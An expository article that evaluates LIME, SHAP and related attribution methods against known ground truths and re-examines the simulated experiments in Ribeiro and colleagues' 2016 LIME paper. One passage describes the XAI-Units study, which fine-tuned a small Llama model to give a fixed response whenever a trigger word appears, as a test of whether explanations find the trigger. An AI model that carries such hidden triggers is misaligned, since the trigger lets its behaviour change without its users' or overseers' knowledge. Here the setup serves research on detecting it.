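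This is a single note, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often LIME does this badly. The result does conflict with Mardaoui and Garreau's theory, under which LIME should rank a linear model's words correctly if it has enough samples. Naylor and colleagues attribute the problem to the large number of features. A clinical note has far more distinct words than the 29-word document on which Mardaoui and Garreau checked their formula, so LIME has far more weights to estimate.

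Naylor and colleagues also scored the true explanations with measures used when the true explanation is unknown. One of their models was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. Across 100 notes, its true explanation had an infidelity of 0.00359, worse than LIME's 0.00348 and SHAP's 0.00333. The true explanations also changed more than LIME's or SHAP's when the researchers replaced some words with similar ones, so choosing an explanation by either measure would have meant rejecting the correct one.

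### Models with interactions

*How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) corrects for SHAP's starting point by adding the average true contribution back to SHAP's score before comparing any scores. In the blood pressure example, the average contribution is $0.02\times125=2.5$, so SHAP's 0.1 becomes 2.6.

Their models are sums of terms, and a term can depend on several features together. For example, in the invented model $F(x)=2x_1+x_2x_3$, the input $(1, 2, 3)$ gives terms of 2 and 6. The 6 comes from $x_2$ and $x_3$ jointly, and the model does not specify how to divide it between them. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) states more generally that a model with such interactions has no unique additive explanation.

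Carmichael and Scheirer therefore add up an explanation's scores for the features in a term and compare only the total. An explanation that gives the three features 2, 4 and 2 is perfect by this standard, and so is one that gives them 2, −10 and 16, because the last two scores add up to 6 in both. If another term linked the first two features, all three would form one group, and only the overall total would count. The test is lenient, so if a method fails it, either the method made a real error or the conversion of its scores introduced the discrepancy.

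They measured error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional and 1 when they have nothing in common. Besides 2,000 generated formulas, they used generalised additive models and neural networks trained on real data. A generalised additive model adds up smooth curves, and the neural networks had the same structure with a small network in place of each curve.

| Data | Model | LIME's error | SHAP's error |
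|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | Additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 |
| Boston house prices | Neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS reoffending scores | Additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 |
| COMPAS reoffending scores | Neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 |
| FICO home loans | Additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 |
| FICO home loans | Neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 |

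On the generated formulas, all five methods tested made larger errors as the number of features and interactions grew. SHAP did best. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the formulas, mostly the more complicated ones, so its average there makes it look better than it was.

SHAP's near-perfect scores are partly due to the correction, because the amount that Carmichael and Scheirer added back comes from the known answer. If SHAP had got the sign wrong and scored blood pressure at −0.1, the corrected score would have been 2.4, still close to the true 2.6. They did not correct LIME's scores this way. Instead, they multiplied each LIME weight by the feature's value to get a contribution, which is right only for a straight line through zero. For example, if a term is $x^2$ and $x$ is 3, the term contributes 9, but the slope at that point is 6, so a surrogate that matched the slope perfectly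 would give $6\times3=18$. This may partly explain LIME's large errors on the additive models, whose curves can bend sharply.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether the methods whose contributions summed most closely to the model's output had the most accurate individual contributions. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.2 to 1 depending on the model and data, so a close sum did not guarantee that the individual contributions were accurate.

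### A neural network that ignores some words

Nobody can list each word's contribution in an ordinary neural network, but Camburu and colleagues found a design in which they could prove that certain words made no difference. The first part of the network selects some of the words in a review, and the second part predicts a score from those words alone. They used three such networks, trained on about 100,000 beer reviews to score a beer's appearance, aroma and palate from 0 to 1.

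An unselected word can still matter if the first part uses it to decide what to select. Camburu and colleagues describe a network that selects only "very" when a review contains "very good", and only "not" when it contains "not good". The second part can learn to treat "very" as praise and "not" as criticism, so "good" affects the score without being selected.

To exclude such cases, Camburu and colleagues gave the network only the selected words, as if they were the whole review. If the first part selected all of them again, the second part received the same input as before and had to return the same score. Deleting the unselected words had therefore changed neither the selection nor the score. The network in the example fails this check because it selects nothing when "very" is the whole review. They dropped every review that failed, which removed 16% of the reviews for appearance, 72%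 for aroma and 39% for palate.

The test also required each review to contain at least one clearly relevant word. A selected word counted as clearly relevant if removing it from the selection changed the score by at least 0.1, the gap between neighbouring ratings. After both filtering steps, about 23% of the reviews remained for appearance, 12% for aroma and 20% for palate.

The test counts two kinds of error: ranking an ignored word first, and ranking an ignored word above a clearly relevant one. Camburu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with L2X, which trains a second network to pick a fixed number of important words.

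| Error | Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored word ranked first | LIME | 4.24% | 14.79% | 2.92% |
| Ignored word ranked first | SHAP | 4.74% | 4.24% | 2.65% |
| Ignored word ranked first | L2X | 6.58% | 12.95% | 12.77% |
| Ignored word above a relevant one | LIME | 24.39% | 32.08% | 13.93% |
| Ignored word above a relevant one | SHAP | 16.81% | 13.53% | 9.20% |
| Ignored word above a relevant one | L2X | 28.85% | 31.61% | 29.83% |

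The networks selected between 9 and 17 words on average from reviews that were often more than 100 words long, so a random ranking would put an ignored word first about nine times in ten. LIME made this mistake far less often, but its mistakes can be hard to spot. In one palate review where the only clearly relevant word was "gorgeous", LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" at the top, although the network had ignored them. A person judging the explanation would probably have approved of "mouthfeel", since palate is partly about how a beer feels in the mouth.

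Some of these may not be mistakes by LIME's own definition of importance. The check removes the unselected words and keeps the selected ones, while LIME removes words of both kinds. Without "gorgeous", the network might select "mouthfeel", and LIME should then give that word some weight. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test for selection explanations and that LIME's are additive. But L2X, which is a selection method, did worse than LIME on most of the counts. A reader who assumed that the prediction depended on LIME's top word would also have been wrong for almost 15% of the aroma reviews.

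### Networks with hand-set weights

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has one simple behaviour. The name comes from unit tests, which check one piece of software at a time. In one network, some inputs cancel others, as when a normal temperature is no longer reassuring because the patient has taken a fever-reducing drug. In another, one input changes how much a second matters, as when salary affects a credit score more for one age group than for another.

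The known scores come from resetting inputs to a baseline, usually zero. The table shows the mean squared errors of LIME with a plain linear surrogate and of two methods that estimate Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits a regression, and Shapley sampling adds features in random orders.

| Behaviour | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the inputs | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
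| Some inputs cancel others | 0.179 | 0.470 | 0.055 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.073 |
| True only if all inputs are true | 0.064 | 0.355 | 0.010 |
| True if any input is true | 0.064 | 0.352 | 0.010 |

LIME was almost perfect on the weighted sum, as the theory predicts, and worse wherever inputs interact. A version of LIME with a Lasso penalty had a small error of 0.005 on the weighted sum, but roughly halved the error on cancelling inputs, to 0.092. KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so the gap between them in the last two rows probably comes from estimation error.

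The tests also uncovered a software fault that nobody could have detected from the scores on an opaque model. DeepLIFT, a method that passes contributions backwards through a network, had an average error of 62.9 on a network in which some inputs were irrelevant. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero.

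For text, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama to give a fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word. They measured the share of an explanation's total score that went to the trigger, which would ideally be 1. LIME's share was 0.018 on this model and 0.367 on a second version that they had trained to respond to the trigger more reliably.

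The simplest method tested removes one word at a time and records the effect. It scored 0.078 on the first model and 1.000 on the second. The first model's response evidently depended on much more than the trigger, so LIME's score of 0.018 there is weak evidence against it. LIME's result on the second model is stronger evidence, because it gave almost two-thirds of the total to words that made no difference when removed one at a time.

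### Removing parts of birds, curves and tables

Removing part of an input may produce something unlike anything the model saw in training, so the model's response to it may mean little. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 benchmark by using artificial data in which the altered inputs are as normal as the originals.

The images are silhouettes of invented birds made of parts such as a beak, wings and a tail. The training set includes birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings is not an unusual input for the network. A part's true importance is the drop in the network's output for the class when that part is removed. Each time series gives the distance from a bird's centre to its outline, point by point. The tables have three numeric features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A feature's true importance is the change in output when its value goes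 down by one step.

They compared nine explanation methods, but used only LIME and KernelSHAP in all three tests. The similarity score is the overlap between the true and estimated importance, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | LIME's similarity | LIME's place | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.293 | Last of six | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.380 |
| Time series | 0.442 | Second of five | RISE, 0.522 |
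| Tables | 0.560 | Last of six | Gradient, 0.980 |

RISE covers random parts of the input and averages the effects on the output. Gradient uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and Integrated Gradients averages that slope along a path from a baseline to the input.

On the images, LIME ranked last on similarity but first on a second measure, the probability that an important pixel ranks above a randomly chosen one. It scored 0.932, while the gradient-based methods were close to the chance level of 0.5. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME's use of image segments, which separate the bird neatly from the background. LIME's explanations identified the bird but didn't distinguish the parts that mattered from the rest of it.

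LIME's last place on the tables says less about its quality, because the known answer and LIME measure different changes. The labels in this test depend on whether the following sum is greater than 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is 1 and $x_3$ is 0.2. The first curve is flat at its top, so lowering $x_1$ by one step reduces the sum by only 0.00006. Lowering $x_3$ by one step reduces it by 0.0019, about 30 times as much, so $x_3$ is much more important by this standard. But LIME, as Miró-Nicolau and colleagues set it up, replaces a feature with zero. This reduces the sum by 0.5 for $x_1$ and by 0.04 for $x_3$, so $x_1$ now ranks as more important. Gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, almost exactly as the known answer does, so its score of 0.98 is expected.

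Another weakness is that the time-series classifier reached an F1 of only 0.63, compared with 0.89 for images and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because removing part of the input shows what the model relies on even when its prediction is wrong. This is an advantage over benchmarks that take the correct explanation from the data.

### Interventions inside a language model

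A large language model has no readable coefficients and no list of words that it provably ignores, but researchers can change its internal state and see how its output changes. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used such interventions in place of a gold set in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They tested SHAP and some related methods, but not LIME.

The model was GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI with 124 million parameters. At each layer, its internal state is a long list of numbers that mean little individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people can often tell what a feature responds to. The autoencoder in this study covered one middle layer and had 32,768 features.

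Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a logistic regression to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. It was right 76% of the time. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to that prediction. They then changed the features in GPT-2 one at a time, either setting a feature to zero or increasing it. After each change, they measured how much more strongly GPT-2 predicted "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word.

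They compared the SHAP scores with the effects of increasing each of 116 features that were active often enough to study. The rank correlation between the size of the score and the size of the effect was 0.26, and 0.28 when they replaced the logistic regression with a small neural network. The sign of a feature's SHAP score had almost no relation to which way GPT-2's preference moved, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16 that could easily be chance.

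SHAP scores are exact for a logistic regression's log-odds, so these low figures don't show that SHAP explained its model badly. But the scores explain the classifier that Xie and Al-Moubayed added, while the interventions measure GPT-2. A feature can help the classifier recognise a positive sentence even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed made this comparison to find out whether the scores reveal anything about the language model, and their result is a reason not to assume that they do.

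Agreement between methods was also poor evidence of faithfulness. On the neural network, SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but none of them closely matched the measured effects.

Scores for single sentences initially looked much better than scores averaged over the whole dataset. When the researchers set features to zero in individual sentences, the single-sentence scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the effect, against −0.27 for the averages. Much of this advantage came from identifying which features were active, because zeroing an inactive feature has no effect. Among active features only, the correlations were 0.20 for the single-sentence scores and 0.29 for the averages. The single-sentence scores were still better on direction, at 0.14 against −0.31.

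Xie and Al-Moubayed also made edits whose effect they knew in advance. They added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to 100 neutral sentences, and deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment from 100 other sentences. The probability that SHAP ranked the changed features above randomly chosen ones was 0.79 for added clauses and 0.52 for deleted words, where 0.5 is chance. The deletions did affect GPT-2, since its preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs.

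They suspect that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out. Another possible reason is that the features tied to the deleted word are no longer active in the shortened sentence, so SHAP has little to score. LIME similarly misses words that a review doesn't contain.

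## Judging one prediction by removing untrustworthy features

An accurate explanation is useful to a doctor or a loan officer only if it helps them decide whether to act on a prediction. In their second simulated experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues labeled some words untrustworthy and measured how well a simulated user following a fixed rule could use an explanation to identify predictions that depended on those words. This test also works on opaque models, because researchers can find the right answer by deleting the words and running the model again.

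### The oracle and the simulated users

In each run, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly labeled 25% of the features untrustworthy. With a vocabulary of about 20,000 words, that is about 5,000 words, and roughly a quarter of the distinct words in a typical review. These words stand in for features that a sensible user would not want a prediction to depend on, such as the newsgroup headers or, in another example from the 2016 paper, a patient's ID number that happened to be strongly correlated with the diagnosis in the training data.

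The trustworthiness oracle is the rule that supplies the right answer. Let $U$ be the set of untrustworthy words, $x^{\setminus U}$ the review without them, and $c$ the class that the explained model predicts. The prediction is untrustworthy if

$$c(x^{\setminus U})\neq c(x)$$

and trustworthy otherwise. Neither the explanation nor the review's true label plays any part in this.

The simulated user sees only the explanation. For LIME, the user takes the surrogate's estimate $g(x')$ and subtracts the weights $w_j$ of all the untrustworthy words in the explanation $E$:

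$$g(x')-\sum_{j\in E\cap U}w_j$$

If the result falls on the other side of 0.5, the surrogate now predicts the other class, and the user mistrusts the prediction. The same rule applies to Parzen, using its own linear approximation. Greedy and random explanations are lists of words without weights, so the user has nothing to subtract and instead mistrusts a prediction if any untrustworthy word appears in the list.

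### Two reviews worked through

The review "great cast, dull plot" has four words, so a quarter of them is one word. The invented classifier gave the review a 0.70 probability of being positive. LIME's surrogate had an intercept of 0.436 and weights of 0.551 for "great" and −0.299 for "dull". The greedy explanation contained only "great". A random explanation of up to ten words would list all four.

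| Untrustworthy word | Model's probability without it | Oracle | LIME user's estimate | LIME user | Greedy user | Random user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.10 | Untrustworthy | 0.137 | Mistrusts | Mistrusts | Mistrusts |
| cast | 0.70 | Trustworthy | 0.688 | Trusts | Trusts | Mistrusts |
| dull | 0.95 | Trustworthy | 0.987 | Trusts | Trusts | Mistrusts |
| plot | 0.70 | Trustworthy | 0.688 | Trusts | Trusts | Mistrusts |

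The LIME user agrees with the oracle whichever word is untrustworthy. The random user mistrusts the prediction every time, because the list always contains the untrustworthy word.

The LIME user can disagree with the true label, as with the small tree that returns 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". For a long restaurant review containing all three words, and with a very wide neighbourhood, LIME's weights were 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. The same calculation gives an intercept of 0.033. If only "food" is untrustworthy, the prediction is trustworthy, because "about" and "everything" remain and the tree still returns 1. But the LIME user subtracts 0.7 from the surrogate's estimate of 1.133, gets 0.433, and mistrusts the prediction.

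The user is wrong here because a linear surrogate can't represent one word as a backup for another. At the software's default width, "food" has a weight of only about 0.57 and the user's estimate stays just above 0.5, so the user would trust the same prediction.

The ten-word limit can cause the opposite error. Suppose a classifier gives a long review a probability of 0.60, and 12 untrustworthy words each add 0.01. Without them the probability is 0.48 and the predicted class changes. If the explanation includes none of the 12, the user has nothing to subtract and trusts the prediction, even if every weight in the explanation is correct.

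### What the scores measure

Ribeiro and colleagues scored each method by F1 on the trustworthy predictions, so trusting an untrustworthy prediction lowers precision and rejecting a trustworthy one lowers recall. The table shows the average F1 over 100 runs, multiplied by 100.

| Reviews | Classifier | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
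| Books | Nearest neighbour | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books | Random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books | Support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs | Logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs | Nearest neighbour | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| DVDs | Random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
| DVDs | Support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

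LIME scored highest in every row, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that all the results were significant at the 1% level. They conclude that LIME helps people judge individual predictions, even though they chose the untrustworthy features artificially.

The random baseline makes LIME's lead look larger than it is. The following calculation isn't in the 2016 paper. Ten randomly chosen words all avoid the untrustworthy quarter with a probability of $0.75^{10}\approx0.056$, so the random user trusts about 5.6% of predictions. Call this share $t$, and let $q$ be the share of predictions that are trustworthy. If the user's trust has nothing to do with the oracle's verdict, precision is $q$, recall is $t$, and

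$$F_1=\frac{2tq}{t+q}$$

Even if every prediction were trustworthy, the random baseline would score only 0.107. Its low score therefore comes mostly from the rule that one untrustworthy word is enough for mistrust. LIME's ten-word explanations would also avoid untrustworthy words only 5.6% of the time, so LIME would have done very badly under this rule too.

The reported scores of 14.2 to 14.8 are about four points above this ceiling. The random explanations may have contained fewer than ten distinct words, because some reviews were very short or the random draw could pick the same word twice. An average of just under nine distinct words would be enough to explain the difference. Trust and trustworthiness are also slightly related, since a review whose ten sampled words are all acceptable probably has fewer bad words than usual. This relation alone would explain the difference only if the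 user never trusted an untrustworthy prediction and $q$ was about 0.7 or lower.

Much the same applies to the greedy method. When a quarter of the words are untrustworthy, a list of three contains none of them 42% of the time, and a list of four 32% of the time. If all the predictions were trustworthy, these lists would score 59 and 48. Greedy's scores of 45 to 58 are therefore roughly what its user's rule would produce with lists of three or four words, although Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how long the lists were. They justify the cruder rule by pointing out that greedy explanations don't show how much each word contributed. But the greedy procedure measures how far the probability falls when it deletes a word, and these figures could have served as rough weights.

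Parzen is therefore the only other method with the same rule as LIME. LIME's lead over it ranges from 1.9 points on the random forests to 12.6 on the logistic regression for books. This is good evidence that LIME's weights were better than Parzen's for this purpose, but the advantage is much smaller than the rest of the table suggests.

### A user who trusts everything

A user who ignored the explanations and trusted every prediction would have a recall of 1 and a precision of $q$, so

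$$F_1=\frac{2q}{1+q}$$

Ribeiro and colleagues report neither this baseline nor $q$. The table, again calculated from the formula, shows how high the score could be.

| Share of predictions that are trustworthy | F1 from trusting everything |
|---|---|
| 70% | 82.4 |
| 80% | 88.9 |
| 85% | 91.9 |
| 90% | 94.7 |
| 95% | 97.4 |

LIME's best score, 96.7, would beat this baseline only if fewer than about 94% of predictions were trustworthy. For its lowest score, 91.8, the limit is about 85%.

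F1 on trustworthy predictions also changes little when a user catches the bad ones, which is the purpose of the explanation. Suppose 370 of the 400 test predictions are trustworthy and 30 are not. One user trusts all 400 and scores 96.1. A second user correctly rejects 20 of the 30 bad predictions but wrongly rejects 15 good ones, and scores 96.6. The scores differ by only half a point, although the second user caught two-thirds of the bad predictions and the first caught none. If F1 were computed on the untrustworthy predictions instead, the second user would score 62 and the first would score 0.

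There is some reason to expect that $q$ was high. In a linear classifier, let $c_i$ be the contribution of word $i$ to the score and $m$ the total, and ignore the intercept, so that the sign of $m$ decides the class. Deleting each word with a probability of one quarter leaves a total that averages $0.75m$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{16}\sum c_i^2}$. If the review has many words and $m$ is positive, the probability that the class changes is about

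$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt3\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Consider a review of 100 words that each contribute either +1 or −1. If 55 are positive and 45 negative, then $m = 10$, the square root is also 10, and the class changes about 4% of the time. With a split of 60 to 40 it almost never changes, while with 52 to 48 it changes about 24% of the time. Deleting words at random removes evidence from both sides, so only close calls are likely to flip.

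*Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) reports a result that fits this pattern, for a model that reads code and predicts whether a software test should pass or fail. Deleting three random statements changed 6% of 300 "fail" predictions, whereas deleting the three statements with the highest attribution scores changed 52%. If predictions about reviews also changed only 6% of the time, trusting everything would score 96.9, higher than any of LIME's scores. But losing three statements of code may matter much less than losing a quarter of a review, so the true $q$ in 2016 could well have been lower.

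Anyone could settle this by rerunning the experiment and counting how often the oracle's verdict was "trustworthy". The instructions for *lime experiments* include a command for this test that lets the user set the length of the explanations and the share of untrustworthy features.

### Random words instead of suspicious ones

Untrustworthy words chosen at random differ from the ones that worry people in practice. The newsgroup headers were a problem because they nearly all pushed the classifier towards atheism. In the review with 55 positive and 45 negative words, suppose the 25 untrustworthy words were all positive. Deleting them would leave 30 positive words against 45 negative, so the prediction would certainly change, whereas deleting 25 random words changes it only 4% of the time.

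Random selection can't favour the kind of word that one explanation method happens to find easily, and with 100 runs the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice. It also separates the quality of the explanation from the quality of the user's judgement, since the user in this test never has to work out why a word is bad. But random selection also makes untrustworthy predictions rarer, so the test provides little evidence about how LIME performs when many bad words support the same class.

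The simulated user also recognizes every untrustworthy word. This is realistic for a patient's ID number, and another experiment in the 2016 paper gives some evidence that it is realistic for ordinary words. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to mark words in LIME's explanations that the newsgroup classifier shouldn't use. The workers removed an average of 200 words. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these, and all of the workers chose 68. Removing the words improved the classifier's accuracy on the separately collected web pages.

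Those workers had an easier job than most users, since "Posting" plainly has nothing to do with atheism. Other bad features may look reasonable. If a set of DVD reviews contained mostly bad reviews of one director's films, a classifier might learn to treat the director's name as criticism, and many readers would accept that. The scores are best read as an upper limit on how well users could do, because the test assumes that they always recognise bad features.

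### Deletion in both the method and the test

LIME learns its weights from copies of the review with words deleted, and the oracle's verdict comes from another such copy. The oracle's copy lacks about a quarter of the words, so it is well inside the region the surrogate fits. At the default width, its closeness weight is 0.87. For a review of 100 distinct words, about 150 of LIME's 15,000 samples would lack exactly 25 words, and about 1,650 would lack between 20 and 30.

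Parzen lacks this advantage because its surrogate comes from the classifier's outputs on complete reviews. Some of LIME's lead may therefore come from the similarity between its samples and the test. The gap might have been smaller if the oracle had replaced the untrustworthy words instead of deleting them.

LIME still had to predict the model's response to a new combination of deletions. A review of 100 distinct words has about $2.4\times10^{23}$ possible sets of 25 words to delete, so the chance that LIME had already sampled the oracle's exact set is practically zero. The restaurant review shows how such a prediction can fail. The overlap is also sensible, because a user who wants to know whether the model's prediction would stay the same without certain words needs an explanation that predicts the effect of removing them.

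Later experiments suggest that an explanation method for language models can look reliable under one kind of word removal and misleading under another. *ICE* (2026) evaluated explanations by changing the input in several ways, such as deleting words or replacing them with retrieved ones. Its estimates of faithfulness differed by as much as 44 percentage points depending on the type of change. In 18 of the 56 English configurations that used deletion, the explanations were "anti-faithful" compared with random baselines.

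### Reviews with holes in them

The oracle also assumes that the model's response to a review with a quarter of its words missing is meaningful. But the prediction may change simply because the text is strange, even if the deleted words were unimportant. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarizes a series of attempts to deal with this problem. One method, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with features removed, to separate a feature's importance from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. A later method, ROAD, fills in the missing parts instead of retraining, and its developers showed that the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the class.

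The user wants to know whether the existing classifier's prediction depended on the untrustworthy words, so retraining wouldn't suit the 2016 oracle. A retrained classifier could learn to use substitutes for those words, and its prediction would show what can be learned without them.

The problem is also smaller in the 2016 experiment than in later work, because none of its four classifiers used word order. For these classifiers, a review with deleted words is equivalent to a shorter review, and the broken grammar has no effect. Deletion could still have side effects, for example if a nearest-neighbour classifier matched the shortened review with other short reviews. Even so, the classifiers' predictions are far easier to interpret than a modern language model's predictions for a sentence with missing words.

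For neural text classifiers, *Robust Infidelity* (2023) found that repeatedly masking words produces inputs unlike normal text, and that models react to these inputs differently. It concludes that researchers can't use scores based on this masking to compare models. The 2016 table mostly avoids this problem because each row compares several explanation methods on the same classifier. It would be less safe to use LIME's column to decide which classifier is easiest to explain, also because $q$ may vary from row to row.

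*Double Trouble* (2021) found that deleting a single word barely affects a classifier's accuracy, which suggests that small deletions do little harm. This may not hold for an oracle that deletes a quarter of the review. The paper also tested a version of LIME that replaces words with suggestions from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. This improved LIME's results on several measures based on ROAR, but it didn't bring the explanations closer to people's annotations.

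Filling in replacements for removed words can keep a text realistic even after larger changes. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), a generator replaced 10% to 50% of the words, and the altered texts stayed close to what the models normally see. But a replacement can restore the information the researcher meant to remove. If the oracle took "great" out of a review and a language model put "wonderful" in its place, the prediction would stay positive, and the oracle would wrongly call it trustworthy. *ICE* acknowledges the same weakness in its retrieved words.

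### Trustworthy is not the same as correct

The oracle's label does not depend on whether the prediction is correct. If the person who wrote "great cast, dull plot" disliked the film, the classifier's positive prediction is wrong, but the oracle would still label it trustworthy if the untrustworthy word was "plot". A correct prediction is labelled untrustworthy if it depended on a header.

Judging a prediction by whether its basis is acceptable, rather than by whether it is correct, is reasonable in an experiment about explanations. People usually need help with new inputs whose labels they don't know, and counting correctness as well would penalise LIME for the classifier's mistakes. However, a high F1 doesn't mean that users would accept the correct predictions and reject the wrong ones, because a classifier can misjudge a review even when it relies on acceptable words.

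The oracle can also label a prediction trustworthy when the model used untrustworthy features to make it. In the restaurant review, the tree stopped as soon as it found the untrustworthy word "food", but the oracle labels the prediction trustworthy because the other two words would have led to the same output. The same can happen when two untrustworthy words have large effects that cancel out. This label may be enough for a user who only has to decide whether to act on the prediction, since the result doesn't depend on the untrustworthy words, but a developer looking for faults would want to know that the model used them.

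### Judging words by their meaning

Outside a simulation, someone has to decide which features are untrustworthy. *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2024) introduced TOWER, a program meant to do this using word meanings. TOWER runs LIME on a prediction and drops the words with low weights. It then uses several sets of word embeddings to measure how closely each remaining word relates to the name of the predicted class, and combines the results into a verdict of trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined. For the newsgroup classifier, one would expect "God" to be closely related to "Christianity", and "Host", in its technical sense, to be unrelated to "atheism".

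TOWER evaluates only correct predictions, so it tests for classifiers that are right for the wrong reasons. Its developers compared its results with human labels and found that it wasn't effective.

TOWER can fail in several ways. It assumes that LIME's explanation is faithful, so if LIME lists a word that the classifier ignored, TOWER judges the prediction by the wrong evidence. It can also misjudge a word like "refund", which is strong evidence of a negative opinion in film reviews but isn't particularly close in meaning to "negative". And a word can be related to the class but still be a bad basis for the prediction, such as the name of a well-known atheist who posted often in one newsgroup.

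Words that seem irrelevant can also reflect a real pattern. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) examines words that strongly influence a fake-review classifier for no reason obvious to people. The researchers asked a language model to propose a language pattern behind each word, then tested whether that pattern predicted deception in the original data and in other data. For instance, someone inventing a review might name the city because they have no details of the place they are reviewing. TOWER would probably reject "Chicago" as unrelated to deception, and so might a person. The word's meaning isn't enough to decide whether to trust it, so the pattern has to be tested on new data.

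More recent projects use other kinds of judge. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) presents REX, a method that learns to withhold poor explanations from the user. In one experiment, a language model with eight billion parameters stood in for an expert in criminal justice. It rated the plausibility of SHAP explanations for predictions about reoffending and listed the features whose scores looked unjustified. REX rejected about 12% more of the low-quality explanations than its closest competitor, and over 20% more than the weakest competitors.

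Unlike TOWER, which compares word meanings, a language model can weigh a feature's value and the direction of its effect. But the language model's ratings still measure plausibility. If a risk model treated a harmless detail as evidence against a defendant, a faithful explanation would show this and look unjustified. Withholding that explanation would hide the fault that the user of a trustworthiness test is trying to find.

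*Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) tests language models that explain the decisions of another program, such as one that chooses actions in a simulated environment. It uses settings where a computer can calculate the right answer, which avoids judgements of plausibility. A model checker, software that works through the possible states of a system, calculates whether each state is safe and how good each available action is. The researchers then ask the language model about these facts, such as whether an action leads to a dead end, and compare its answers with the calculated ones.

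This gives the test an exact oracle for facts about the environment, whereas the 2016 oracle queried the model that LIME was explaining. A language model could answer every question about the environment correctly and still give the wrong reason for a particular decision. The paper therefore treats passing as a necessary condition for faithful explanations, because a model that can't tell a safe state from an unsafe one has no sound basis for explaining why a program avoided it.

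## Choosing between two models trained with injected noisy features

In their third simulated experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether a user who reads a few explanations can tell which of two models will do better on new data when both have similar accuracy on held-out data.

"Why Should I Trust You?" adds ten artificial features to the book and DVD reviews. Each feature acts as an extra word that some reviews contain. In the training and validation data, it appears in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appears in 10% of both. A model can therefore learn to use these features during development, but they are useless on the test data, much like the newsgroup headers.

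Ribeiro and colleagues split the 1,600 training reviews 80/20, into 1,280 for training and 320 for validation. They then trained pairs of 30-tree random forests until they had a pair that differed by at most 0.1% in validation accuracy and at least 5% in test accuracy. One review is 0.31% of the validation set, so the two forests must have classified the same number of validation reviews correctly. On the 400 test reviews, one forest had to get at least 20 more right than the other.

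Two forests trained on the same data can differ this much because training involves chance. At each split, scikit-learn by default considers only a random subset of the features, whose size is the square root of the total. With about 20,000 words, that is about 141 features. The subset includes at least one of the ten artificial features about 7% of the time, so on average only two of the 30 trees could use one at their first split. Some forests will therefore rely on the artificial features much more than others.

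### How much the noise can help

The following calculations aren't in the 2016 paper. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and an artificial feature appears in 20% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones. Seeing the feature doubles the odds that a review is positive, and not seeing it multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. A classifier that used only this feature would be right 55% of the time.

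The ten features together are more informative. If they all favour the positive class and occur independently within each class, a review that contains $k$ of them has odds of being positive of

$$2^k\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\right)^{10-k}$$

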